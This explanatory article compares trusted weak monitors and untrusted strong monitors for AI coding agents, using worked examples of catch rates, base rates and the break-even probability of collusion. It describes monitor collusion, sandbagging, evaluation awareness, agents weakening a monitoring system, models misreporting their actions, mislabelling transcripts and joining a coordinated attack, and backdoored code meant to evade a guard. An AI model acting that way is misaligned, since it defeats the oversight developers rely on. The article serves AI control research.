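# Trusted weak monitors and untrusted strong monitors for AI agents

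## What are a trusted weak monitor and an untrusted strong monitor?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running programs, editing files and sending messages, often for hours without a person watching. Software companies use them to write and propose changes to their code. Agents propose more changes than engineers have time to read, so a company has a second model, called the monitor, that reads every change and scores how suspicious it looks. Engineers then examine the changes with the highest scores. Researchers call the monitor trusted if it is a weaker model that the company has good reason to believe is honest, and untrusted if it is a copy of the agent. The copy understands more of what it reads than the weaker model does, but it might deliberately give the agent's harmful changes low scores.

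Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes in a day, and 10 of them would do harm: one opens a hole in a login system, say, and another deletes a security log. The monitor gives each change a score from 0 to 100. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every change that scores at or above it. The catch rate is the share of the harmful changes that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless changes that it flags. The engineers have time to read 20 changes a day, or 2% of the total, and that share is the review budget. With invented figures, one monitor's results might move with the threshold like this:

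| Threshold | Harmful changes flagged (of 10) | Harmless changes flagged (of 990) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 80 | 6 | 14 | 60% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 60 | 9 | 61 | 90% | 6.2% | 7% |

With a review budget of 2%, the company has to set the threshold at 80, and four harmful changes go through unread. The monitor gave three of those four a score between 60 and 80, but it gave dozens of harmless changes scores in the same range. A better monitor would rank more of the harmful changes above the harmless ones. If it put eight of the ten harmful changes among its top 20, the company would catch 80% of them in the same reading time. Researchers compare monitors at a fixed false-alarm rate or a fixed review budget because a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

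Serious alerts in real deployments are much rarer than one in a hundred. In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents. The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning after a session ends, and it passes suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity across tens of millions of sessions, or at most one such alert per ten thousand sessions. When harm is that rare, nearly everything a monitor flags is harmless, and the false-alarm rate almost equals the review budget. A company also learns little about its monitor's catch rate from ordinary work, which contains so few harmful actions.

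All of these measures assume that the monitor reports what it notices. A monitor colludes when it notices harm and deliberately doesn't report it. In the example, a colluding monitor would recognise the hole in the login system but still give the change a score of 5. That score would look the same as an honest mistake in the company's records.

A trusted monitor is one that its developer judges very unlikely to let harm pass on purpose. An untrusted monitor is one that might, even if no one has caught it doing so. "Weak" and "strong" describe a model's ability, while "trusted" and "untrusted" describe the state of the evidence about it. Weak models are usually the trusted ones and strong models the untrusted ones, but there can be exceptions. A weak model that an attacker had tampered with would be untrusted. A strong model whose honesty someone could prove would be trusted, and there would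 be little reason to use any other monitor.

### The grounds for trust

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. To sabotage work without being caught, a model has to work out a harmful plan, carry it out over many steps without making a mistake, and keep the traces out of everything that people and other models read. If a model fails at this when researchers ask it to try, it is unlikely to succeed without being asked.

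A developer can also use behavioural tests to argue that a model does not want to do harm. Here, a model "wants" an outcome if its behaviour steers towards that outcome across many situations, whatever may or may not lie behind the behaviour. In the tests, researchers give the model simulated jobs, some of which offer a chance to deceive, and observe what it does.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses both arguments and states them as matters of degree. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, says the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which is the argument from weakness. It also says that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment is a tendency in a model that departs from what its developer intends, and pervasive misalignment runs through all of the model's work instead of showing up only in particular situations.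 Four lines of evidence support this second claim. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two lines of evidence, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It calls it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, its experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially and a review of the training its current models actually had.

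The conclusion is stronger than any of its four supports. That can be sound reasoning if the supports are independent, because several fairly reliable pieces of evidence can be very convincing together. It is less sound if several of them share a flaw. If pervasive misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

The argument from weakness also supports the argument from tests, because a behavioural test is informative only if the model cannot see through it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cites the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as one reason to think it could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The report rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". When a new model is more capable, its developer can take less reassurance from weakness,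 and therefore less from tests.

A model's weakness protects better against some harms than others. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would take long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, and less reassuring about harms that could come from a single action. Collusion by a monitor fits neither description well. The monitor only has to give one low score, which needs no planning, but it must first recognise the sabotage, and weak models do that badly.

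A monitor is called weak by comparison with the agent whose work it reads, but its ability to plan and hide sabotage depends on its absolute capability. As models improve, a monitor can therefore stay weaker than its agent while becoming more able to plan and hide sabotage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that the most capable models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. In mid-2026, a monitor a full year behind matches the frontier of mid-2025, which came at least a year and a half after the strongest models of 2023. A developer who always uses last year's model as the trusted monitor is therefore trusting a more capable model each year, with less reason to trust it. Keeping the same old model avoids this, but then the agent's work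 moves further beyond what the monitor can follow.

Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a model that a developer might pick as a trusted monitor today. It is less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, which reports the model's test results, rates its alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. This increase is what one would expect if weakness becomes less of a reason to trust models with each generation.

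### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than doing real work. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This count misses cases where a model notices the test but doesn't write about it, so the measured rate is best treated as a minimum. In a 2025 OpenAI training run that the company studied with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%.

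A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside the test, but nobody can tell from the result whether it did. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's admission that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand the monitoring around them better, than its researchers believe. The company also worries about sandbagging, which means performing worse on purpose during a test. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

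Sandbagging would directly undermine the argument from weakness, because a model that hides its skill looks like a model without any. Evaluation awareness undermines the argument from tests. It could also affect several of Anthropic's four lines of evidence at once, since both the tests of a new model and much of the experience with older ones rely on observing models in situations they might have recognised as tests. A weak monitor still has an advantage here, because good behaviour in a test is stronger evidence when the model is less able to tell the test from real work.

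So far, the evidence for calling a model "trusted" has come mostly from the company that wants to use it, and outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. They worked only from the text of Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers expect later engagements to have different terms.

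### Why developers do not presume their strongest models trustworthy

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low". The August Risk Report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page report, lists this change first. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low".

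The September rating did not return to "very low", even though the model had tested well. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, but adds that the company's alignment testing "still has limits". Keeping the rating at "low" is reasonable if, as seems right, a more capable model has to meet a higher standard to earn the same trust. A "low" rating also does not mean that Anthropic would let the model work unmonitored. The argument for the rating includes claims about safeguards, among them the monitoring of internal use, so it would be circular to cite the rating as a reason for trusting the model as a monitor.

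OpenAI's recent models show that trust can also fall from one version to the next. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the scope that users authorise. At the end of September, the company shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over concerns about staying within scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It also relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. A model that misreports its own actions is a poor choice for monitoring another model. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents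 had weakened part of an internal monitoring system during coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Experiments suggest the same thing, though they are contrived and call for caution. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in high-stakes simulations and describe some cases where the models covertly changed code and others where they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened downstream. Labelling transcripts is close to a monitor's job. The simulations show that current models can behave this way under some conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

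None of this is evidence that a current frontier model would collude if asked to monitor a copy of itself. Developers treat such a monitor as untrusted because mistakenly trusting it is much worse than mistakenly distrusting it. A company that distrusts an honest monitor spends money on unnecessary precautions, while a company that trusts a colluding monitor wrongly believes that its agent is being checked.

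### Which kind will be the normal one?

Greenblatt and colleagues described the choice between a trusted weak monitor and an untrusted strong one in *AI Control* (December 2023), a wider study of how to get useful work safely from a powerful model that might be working against its developers. Later direct comparisons have broadly found that a stronger monitor catches more if it is honest, but can lose much or all of this advantage if it colludes and nobody has taken precautions. Casper and Mindermann cite the 2023 work briefly when they list open research problems, which include how people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" can monitor smarter untrusted systems. They also call the unverified alignment of the overseeing models a core gap.

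Some researchers expect the weak monitor to be standard because it is safer. It fails mostly because it doesn't understand what it is reviewing, and developers can measure those failures in advance by giving it known sabotage to find. The same test can't establish whether a strong model would stay honest on the one occasion that mattered. A different and older model is also less likely to share the agent's blind spots or any hidden aims the agent might have. These researchers think developers should accept a lower catch rate that they can trust, then raise it with more human review.

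Others expect strong monitors to prevail, because it is so hard to establish full trust in any model that is still useful. If every monitor is untrusted to some degree, they argue, a developer gains little by picking a less able one and calling it trusted, and would do better to use the most able one and guard against collusion. A small model may not be independent of a large one either, because companies often train small models to imitate large ones, and a small model might pick up the large one's bad tendencies along with its skills. Supporters of this view can also point out that OpenAI built its internal monitor on one of its strongest models of the time. The misbehaviour that developers mostly see in coding agents is overeagerness to finish the task, and catching it depends more on understanding the work closely than on using a monitor proven to be trustworthy.

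A company can run both kinds of monitor on the same actions and have people review anything either one flags, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Casper and Mindermann also describe a way to avoid the choice, based on work by Bengio and colleagues on a "Scientist AI". This system would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action breaks a safety rule, and block the action if necessary, without being an agent itself. It would be a strong monitor that developers could trust because of how they had built it. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can do this at the frontier.

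The two camps differ mainly over whether trusted monitors will remain available. The case for the weak monitor requires that, for each new agent, some model is capable enough to follow the agent's work but still too limited, or too well understood, to deceive its developer. Those who favour strong monitors expect the range of such models to narrow until none is left. Sonnet 5's risk rating is higher than those of earlier Sonnets, which slightly supports their forecast, but it is still "very low", and a developer looking for a trusted monitor in 2026 has candidates to choose from.

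## How likely must collusion be before the weaker monitor is the better choice?

A strong monitor catches more harm than a weak one if it is honest, but it might collude with the agent. On the simplest assumptions, the weak monitor is the better choice when the probability of collusion exceeds the proportion by which its catch rate falls short of the honest strong monitor's.

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A trusted weak monitor catches 60% of the harmful actions. An untrusted strong monitor catches 90% of them when it is not colluding. Both have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

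### Nearly all alarms are false

With 9,990 harmless actions and a false-alarm rate of 1%, each monitor raises about 100 false alarms. The weak monitor also raises 6 real ones, so just under 6% of its 106 alarms are real. The strong monitor raises 9 real ones, so just over 8% of its 109 alarms are real. With either monitor, more than nine in ten of the alarms that engineers check will be false.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then:

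share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, false alarms far outnumber real ones unless f is also very small. People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore p, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

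Axelsson was writing about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If the software flagged all 20, along with about 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. Catching only 70% of the intrusion records would lower that share to 58%. But raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, even if the software still caught all 20.

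Judging by OpenAI's alert figures, harm appears to be rarer in real deployments than in the invented example, and even those figures may overstate how common it is. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief, many of the moderate alerts came from the company's own staff testing the system, and no real session in five months triggered an alert at the highest severity. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, the weak monitor in the example would raise about 1,700 false alarms for each real one, and the strong monitor about 1,100.

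Because most alarms are false, engineers have almost the same amount to read with either monitor, and a developer can compare the two on catch rate alone. The false alarms would also make collusion hard to spot. If the strong monitor let all ten harmful actions through, its alarms would fall from 109 to 100, but the number of false alarms would typically vary by about ten between batches of 10,000 actions anyway.

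### Why a lower threshold can't fix collusion

These comparisons use signal detection theory, which measures separately how well a monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones and how readily it raises an alarm. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) calls the first "sensitivity" and the second "response bias". Moving the alarm threshold changes only the response bias, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together.

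One measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless items, measured in standard deviations. In the invented example, d′ is about 2.6 for the weak monitor and 3.6 for the honest strong one. These values assume that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that real scores may not.

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with breast X-rays. A radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting on a 2% chance might find 95 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 healthy women.

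Swets and colleagues also give a formula for the threshold that does best on average. It says how many times more likely the evidence must be if the condition is present than if it is absent:

required ratio = (share of harmless cases / share of harmful cases) × (stake in a harmless case / stake in a harmful case)

The stake in a case is the gain from judging it correctly plus the loss from judging it wrongly. In the invented example, harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. If the stake in a harmful action is 100 times the stake in a harmless one, the required ratio is about 10. This means flagging any action with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful, so a sensible developer accepts many false alarms.

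The formula works for X-rays because the image doesn't depend on what the radiologist will do with it, but a colluding monitor's scores depend on what will happen to the action. If a weak but honest monitor is unsure about a harmful action and scores it just below the threshold, the developer can catch it by lowering the threshold and reading more actions. But if a colluding monitor gives the same action the lowest score it can, the developer would have to flag nearly everything to catch it.

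### The break-even point

Let q be the chance that the strong monitor colludes, and suppose for now that a colluding monitor lets all the harm through. The strong monitor then catches 90% of the harm with probability 1 − q and none of it with probability q, so its expected catch rate is 0.9(1 − q). The weak monitor catches 60% whatever q is. The two are equal when:

0.9(1 − q) = 0.6, so q = 1 − 0.6/0.9 = 1/3

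The weak monitor catches more on average if q, the probability of collusion, is above one third. The strong monitor's expected catch rate is 81% at q = 10%, well above the weak monitor's, but falls to 45% at q = 50%, well below it.

The break-even value of q is 1 minus the ratio of the weak monitor's catch rate to the strong one's. In the example, the strong monitor would be better until q reached 67% if the weak one caught only 30%, but only until q reached 11% if the weak one caught 80%. The collusion risk a developer should accept therefore depends heavily on how good the available weak monitors are.

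A colluding monitor might hide only some of the harm it notices. If it hid half, the break-even probability of collusion would be two thirds instead of one third.

### The chance of collusion depends on the agent's intentions

The agent and the monitor are copies of the same model. Sabotage mostly happens when that model is misaligned, and in those cases the monitor probably is too. So a developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is misaligned would be wrong to set q at 5% or less on the grounds that an aligned monitor has no reason to collude. It would also be wrong to conclude from that value of q that the strong monitor will catch about 86% of sabotage.

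Suppose five of 100 developers in this position have a misaligned model. The other 95 have no sabotage for either monitor to catch. In each of the five cases, the agent commits sabotage and the strong monitor, a copy of the agent, checks the work. If the copy colludes in four of the five, only 4% of all the developers have a colluding monitor, but q is 80%. Across the five, the strong monitor catches an average of 18% of the sabotage, while the weak monitor catches 60%.

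So q must be the chance that the monitor colludes given that the agent means harm. It equals the probability that a copy shares the agent's aim, multiplied by the probability that a copy with that aim stays silent. It could be far below 100%, because two copies of a model don't always behave alike. They receive different instructions and read different material, and even a copy with the same aim might report the harm if it suspected it was being tested.

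Whether a copy shares the aim depends on the kind of misalignment. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model has consistent harmful goals, from context-dependent misalignment, which particular situations trigger. A copy would very probably share a coherent goal but might not share a context-dependent one. However, a monitor reads the agent's transcript, so it could come across the same material that triggered the agent's misalignment.

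Anthropic thought that examining the model's internal workings would probably have caught coherent misaligned goals active in many contexts, but not context-dependent ones in situations its researchers hadn't studied. If that is right, any deliberate harm that remains after such checks is more likely to be context-dependent, which lowers q. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 40% of sabotage comes from coherent misalignment, and the copy colludes in 70% of those cases. The other 60% comes from context-dependent misalignment, and the copy colludes in 10% of those. Then q is 28% + 6% = 34%, almost exactly the break-even value.

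Direct evidence about q is hard to get. Anthropic ran a few small tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as a monitor, in situations where a misaligned model might overlook another copy's bad behaviour. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, though the tests relied largely on automatic grading by Claude Opus 4.5. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 is not misaligned, but much weaker evidence about q, because an aligned model's behaviour doesn't show what a misaligned one would do.

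Copies of a model can also misbehave together in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, over 90% of 533 OpenAI agents active on a shared message board joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. However, these agents could persuade one another, and a monitor might have no such contact with the agent it checks.

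### Accidents favour the strong monitor

Agents also do harm by accident. An agent might delete a security log after mistaking it for a temporary file. A copy of the agent that reviews this mistake has no shared plan to protect, so a monitor that would hide sabotage might still report accidents.

Suppose that five of the ten harmful actions are accidents, and that the strong monitor catches 80% of accidents while the weak one catches 50%. For deliberate harm, the rates are still 90% and 60%. The weak monitor now catches 55% of all harm, and the strong one catches 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9(1 − q) = 0.85 − 0.45q. The two are equal when q is two thirds, which is twice the earlier break-even probability. If more than two thirds of the harm were accidental, the strong monitor would catch more on average even if it were certain to collude on the rest.

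The 5% chance of misalignment enters the calculation by affecting how much of the expected harm is deliberate. Suppose every model causes five accidents in 10,000 actions, and a misaligned one also commits five acts of sabotage. At 5%, the developer should expect five accidents and an average of 0.25 acts of sabotage. Judged by the number of incidents alone, the strong monitor is clearly better.

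But a developer probably cares much more about sabotage than about an accident. If sabotage is 20 times as bad, the two kinds of harm carry equal weight and the break-even value is again two thirds. If it is 100 times as bad, the break-even value falls to 40%. So two developers who agree about how likely their model is to be misaligned and how likely it is to collude could still choose different monitors because they disagree about how bad sabotage would be.

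When an agent breaks a rule because it is overeager to finish its task, the violation is neither an accident nor sabotage. A monitor that is a copy of the agent might make the same misjudgement and let the violation pass, which would lower its catch rate without any collusion.

### Flagging what either monitor flags

In the simpler case where all ten harmful actions are deliberate, people could review whatever either monitor flags. If the strong monitor is honest and the two monitors make errors independently, both miss a harmful action 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the time, so together they catch 96%. If the strong monitor colludes, the weak one still catches 60%. With q at one third, the expected catch rate is (2/3 × 96%) + (1/3 × 60%) = 84%, compared with 60% for either monitor alone.

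It is optimistic to assume that the two monitors' misses are independent. If the strong monitor missed only actions that the weak one also missed, the pair would catch 90% when the strong monitor was honest, and the average catch rate would be 80%. That is still far better than using one monitor.

The pair also raises about 199 false alarms, nearly twice as many as one monitor, and only about 4% of its alarms are real. The false alarms could reduce the benefit, because people who see too many of them stop taking alarms seriously. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) makes this point about monitors for AI agents, citing earlier research on trust in warning systems. Axelsson thought that most operators would stop trusting a system if even half of its alarms were false, though he based this on studies of industrial plants and found no experiments on computer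 security.

A fairer comparison holds the number of false alarms fixed. The developer can raise both thresholds until each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, so that the pair raises about 100 false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, the weak monitor's catch rate falls to about 50% and the honest strong monitor's to about 85%. Together they catch about 92% if the strong monitor is honest and 50% if it colludes. With q at one third, the average is 78%, so the pair keeps most of its improvement without giving the engineers more to read. On average, the stricter pair catches more than the weak monitor alone at its original threshold as long as q is below about 77%.

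The table gives the number of harmful actions caught, out of ten, in each case:

| Arrangement | Strong monitor honest | Strong monitor colludes | Average at q = 1/3 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitor alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Strong monitor alone | 9 | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| Either flags, original thresholds | 9.6 | 6 | 8.4 | 199 |
| Either flags, stricter thresholds | 9.2 | 5 | 7.8 | 100 |

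Running the more expensive monitor only on actions that the cheaper one selects could cost less than running both on every action, but it would also change which actions the pair catches.

### The average and the worst case

At break-even, the two single monitors let through the same number of harmful actions on average, but their risks are very different. The weak monitor lets through about four of ten, while the strong monitor lets through one if it is honest and all ten if it colludes.

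Every copy of the strong monitor has the same training, so if one would cover for the agent, the others probably would too. Averages may therefore be a poor guide to the risk of collusion. They are a good guide when a developer faces many separate risks, because good luck with some offsets bad luck with others, but the results may not balance out in this way when the same model checks every action.

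Often a developer mainly needs to catch a sabotaging agent once, because one confirmed case would prompt an investigation. Suppose the agent makes three attempts and the monitor's errors on them are independent. The weak monitor catches at least one attempt 94% of the time, and an honest strong monitor does so 99.9% of the time. Because this gap is small, the break-even value of q falls from one third to about 6%. With two attempts it is about 15%. These low figures depend on the weak monitor's errors being independent. If the agent repeats a trick that the weak monitor can't detect, extra attempts don't make it more likely to be caught, and the break-even value stays at one third.

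A cautious developer also has to allow for not knowing q. Suppose it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, with every value equally likely. The strong monitor's average catch rate then depends only on the mean of q, 35%, at which the two monitors are almost level. But its expected catch rate could be as high as 81% or as low as 36%, and the developer may have no way to find out where it falls before the harm is done. The developer can, however, measure the weak monitor's failures in advance with planted tests. If some of the possible harm is irreversible, it is reasonable to choose the more predictable monitor even if it catches somewhat less on average.

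Looking only at the worst case would be too cautious. If the probability of collusion, q, is 5%, a developer who insists on the weak monitor catches six harmful actions in ten, compared with an expected 8.6 for the strong monitor. Flagging an action when either monitor raises an alarm is a better precaution, because the weak monitor limits the damage if the strong one colludes, and the strong one's catches still count if it does not.

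The table leaves out the weak monitor's worst case. The weak monitor's 60% catch rate is an average over different kinds of sabotage, and an agent trying to cause harm can choose the kinds a weaker model doesn't recognize. If that lowered the catch rate on deliberate harm to 30%, the break-even value of q would be two thirds, and if the weak monitor caught nothing, the strong monitor would be at least as good at any value of q.

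## How well can a weaker model judge a stronger one's work?

The break-even probability of collusion depends on the weak monitor's catch rate, and the examples so far have assumed a value for that rate. In experiments, weaker models judge stronger models' work fairly well when a mistake conflicts with something they can check, such as a test result or a written specification, but much worse when recognising the mistake takes knowledge they don't have.

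### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates income tax. The agent has to understand the tax rules and turn them into code. A monitor can check the program without that skill if someone has already worked out the correct tax for, say, 200 incomes. It only has to run the program on those incomes and compare the results.

Suppose the agent builds a password-reset feature that emails the user a secret link, and the secret part is generated from the time of the request in milliseconds. Every test passes because the email arrives, the link works once, and then it expires. But an attacker who knows the minute in which someone asked for a reset has only 60,000 possible links to try. A monitor that doesn't know why predictable secrets are dangerous could read every line of this code and find nothing wrong. Current weak models would probably recognise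 this well-known flaw, but they can miss less familiar ones in the same way.

Small checks can be useful when the whole argument is too hard to follow. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe an organiser who must decide whether a long conference schedule contains any conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a single random check has a 1% chance of exposing this, however persuasive the schedule's author is. Checking all 100 would expose it for certain, but each check could also wrongly reject a good schedule. If each check had a 1% chance of doing so, checking all 100 would reject 63% of faultless schedules.

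*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) classifies false claims as easy to detect if they violate syntax, arithmetic, cited evidence, a formal specification or well-indexed facts. An agent hiding sabotage would avoid false claims of all these kinds.

Some evidence suggests that checking work is easier than producing it, even without outside aids. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, had three models solve problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. According to human annotators' verdicts, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* presents this as a reason to hope that a verifier need not be as powerful as the model it checks. But the result shows only that the models did better than approving every step, because a model that did that would judge exactly as many steps correctly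 as it had written correctly.

### Learning from a weak teacher

Some of the best-known early evidence on weak overseers is about training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model could teach a much stronger one. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a strong model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same strong model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure was:

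performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling were 80%, the student would have recovered half of the gap.

On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Of the three kinds of task, this is the most similar to monitoring because it involves judging another model's output.

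The student could outperform its teacher because it already had most of the relevant knowledge and only had to learn from the labels which of it to use. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) derives a mathematical version of this idea, in which the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals its disagreement with the teacher. Burns and colleagues also found that students copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer.

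A weak monitor can't count on the model it oversees to correct its mistakes. If it gives a harmful change a low suspicion score, the change goes through, and an agent that intended the harm has no reason to correct the score, even if it understands the harm better than the monitor does. A teacher that is right 60% of the time may produce a student that is right 70% of the time, but a monitor that catches 60% of harmful actions gets no similar improvement from the agent's greater ability.

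A developer could train a strong model to be a monitor using labels from a trusted weak model. The strong model might well be more accurate than the weak one, but it would still be untrusted, however well it scored on the labelled examples.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's success depends on how far its ability falls short of the other model's. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. In their games, a "guard" tries to stop an attacker:

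guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, the guard wins half the time. If its rating is 400 points lower, it wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers gave each model one rating as a guard and another as an attacker, both based on how often it won. As a measure of general ability, they took its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A 400-point gap there means that people should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines that relate general ability to skill in each game, and used the lines to estimate how often a guard would succeed against an attacker 400 points above it in general ability:

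| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its developer in a simulated story | 9.4% |

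A judge guessing at random would score 50% in Debate, so its figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The estimates also allow for a chain of intermediate models between the guard and the strongest model where this helps, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. A weak guard overseeing the strongest model directly would do no better than these figures and might do worse.

Backdoor Code is the game most like a monitor's job. The attacker modifies a short Python program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one input of the attacker's choice. The attacker wins if the change works and the guard doesn't flag it. In the matches the researchers ran, even the strongest attackers won barely more than half the time against the weakest guards. The 10% estimate therefore seems to rest on extending the fitted lines well beyond those matches, and is a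 poor guide to any real monitor's catch rate.

The patterns behind the estimate are more useful. Stronger attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no better at deceiving the guard. Guards improved very little with general ability, so a developer would have gained little in this game by choosing a stronger monitor. In the other three games, the guard's rating rose faster with general ability than the attacker's did. These results all come from small programs and models now well behind the frontier, such as GPT-4o. The researchers note that people often found the backdoors obvious, and that a real attack could spread across many files.

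Research on ordinary mistakes is less encouraging about strong agents. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had a range of models check answers from a range of other models, and found that the checkers recognised wrong answers less often when a more capable model had produced them. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which gives a checker an easy reason to reject the answer. A strong model may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well even though it is wrong.

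A trusted monitor's catch rate can therefore fall when the company upgrades its agent, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The measured rate also depends on whose mistakes the developer uses in the test. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of the errors a particular model tends to make, so the test has to use that model's own errors. Planted tests written by an older model, or by engineers in a hurry, could make a weak monitor look better than it would be against the current agent.

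### Debate and consultancy

A judge that can't assess an answer alone might do better with help from a stronger model. In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer, and the weaker judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two strong models argue against each other before the judge, which may help if false arguments are easier to expose than to defend.

Experiments in 2024 gave this hope limited support. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate and consultancy with letting the judge answer unaided. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer to argue for. Debate also beat unaided judging when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Much of debate's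 advantage over unaided judging may therefore have come from passing on information that the judge lacked, which is of little use to a monitor that can already see the agent's code.

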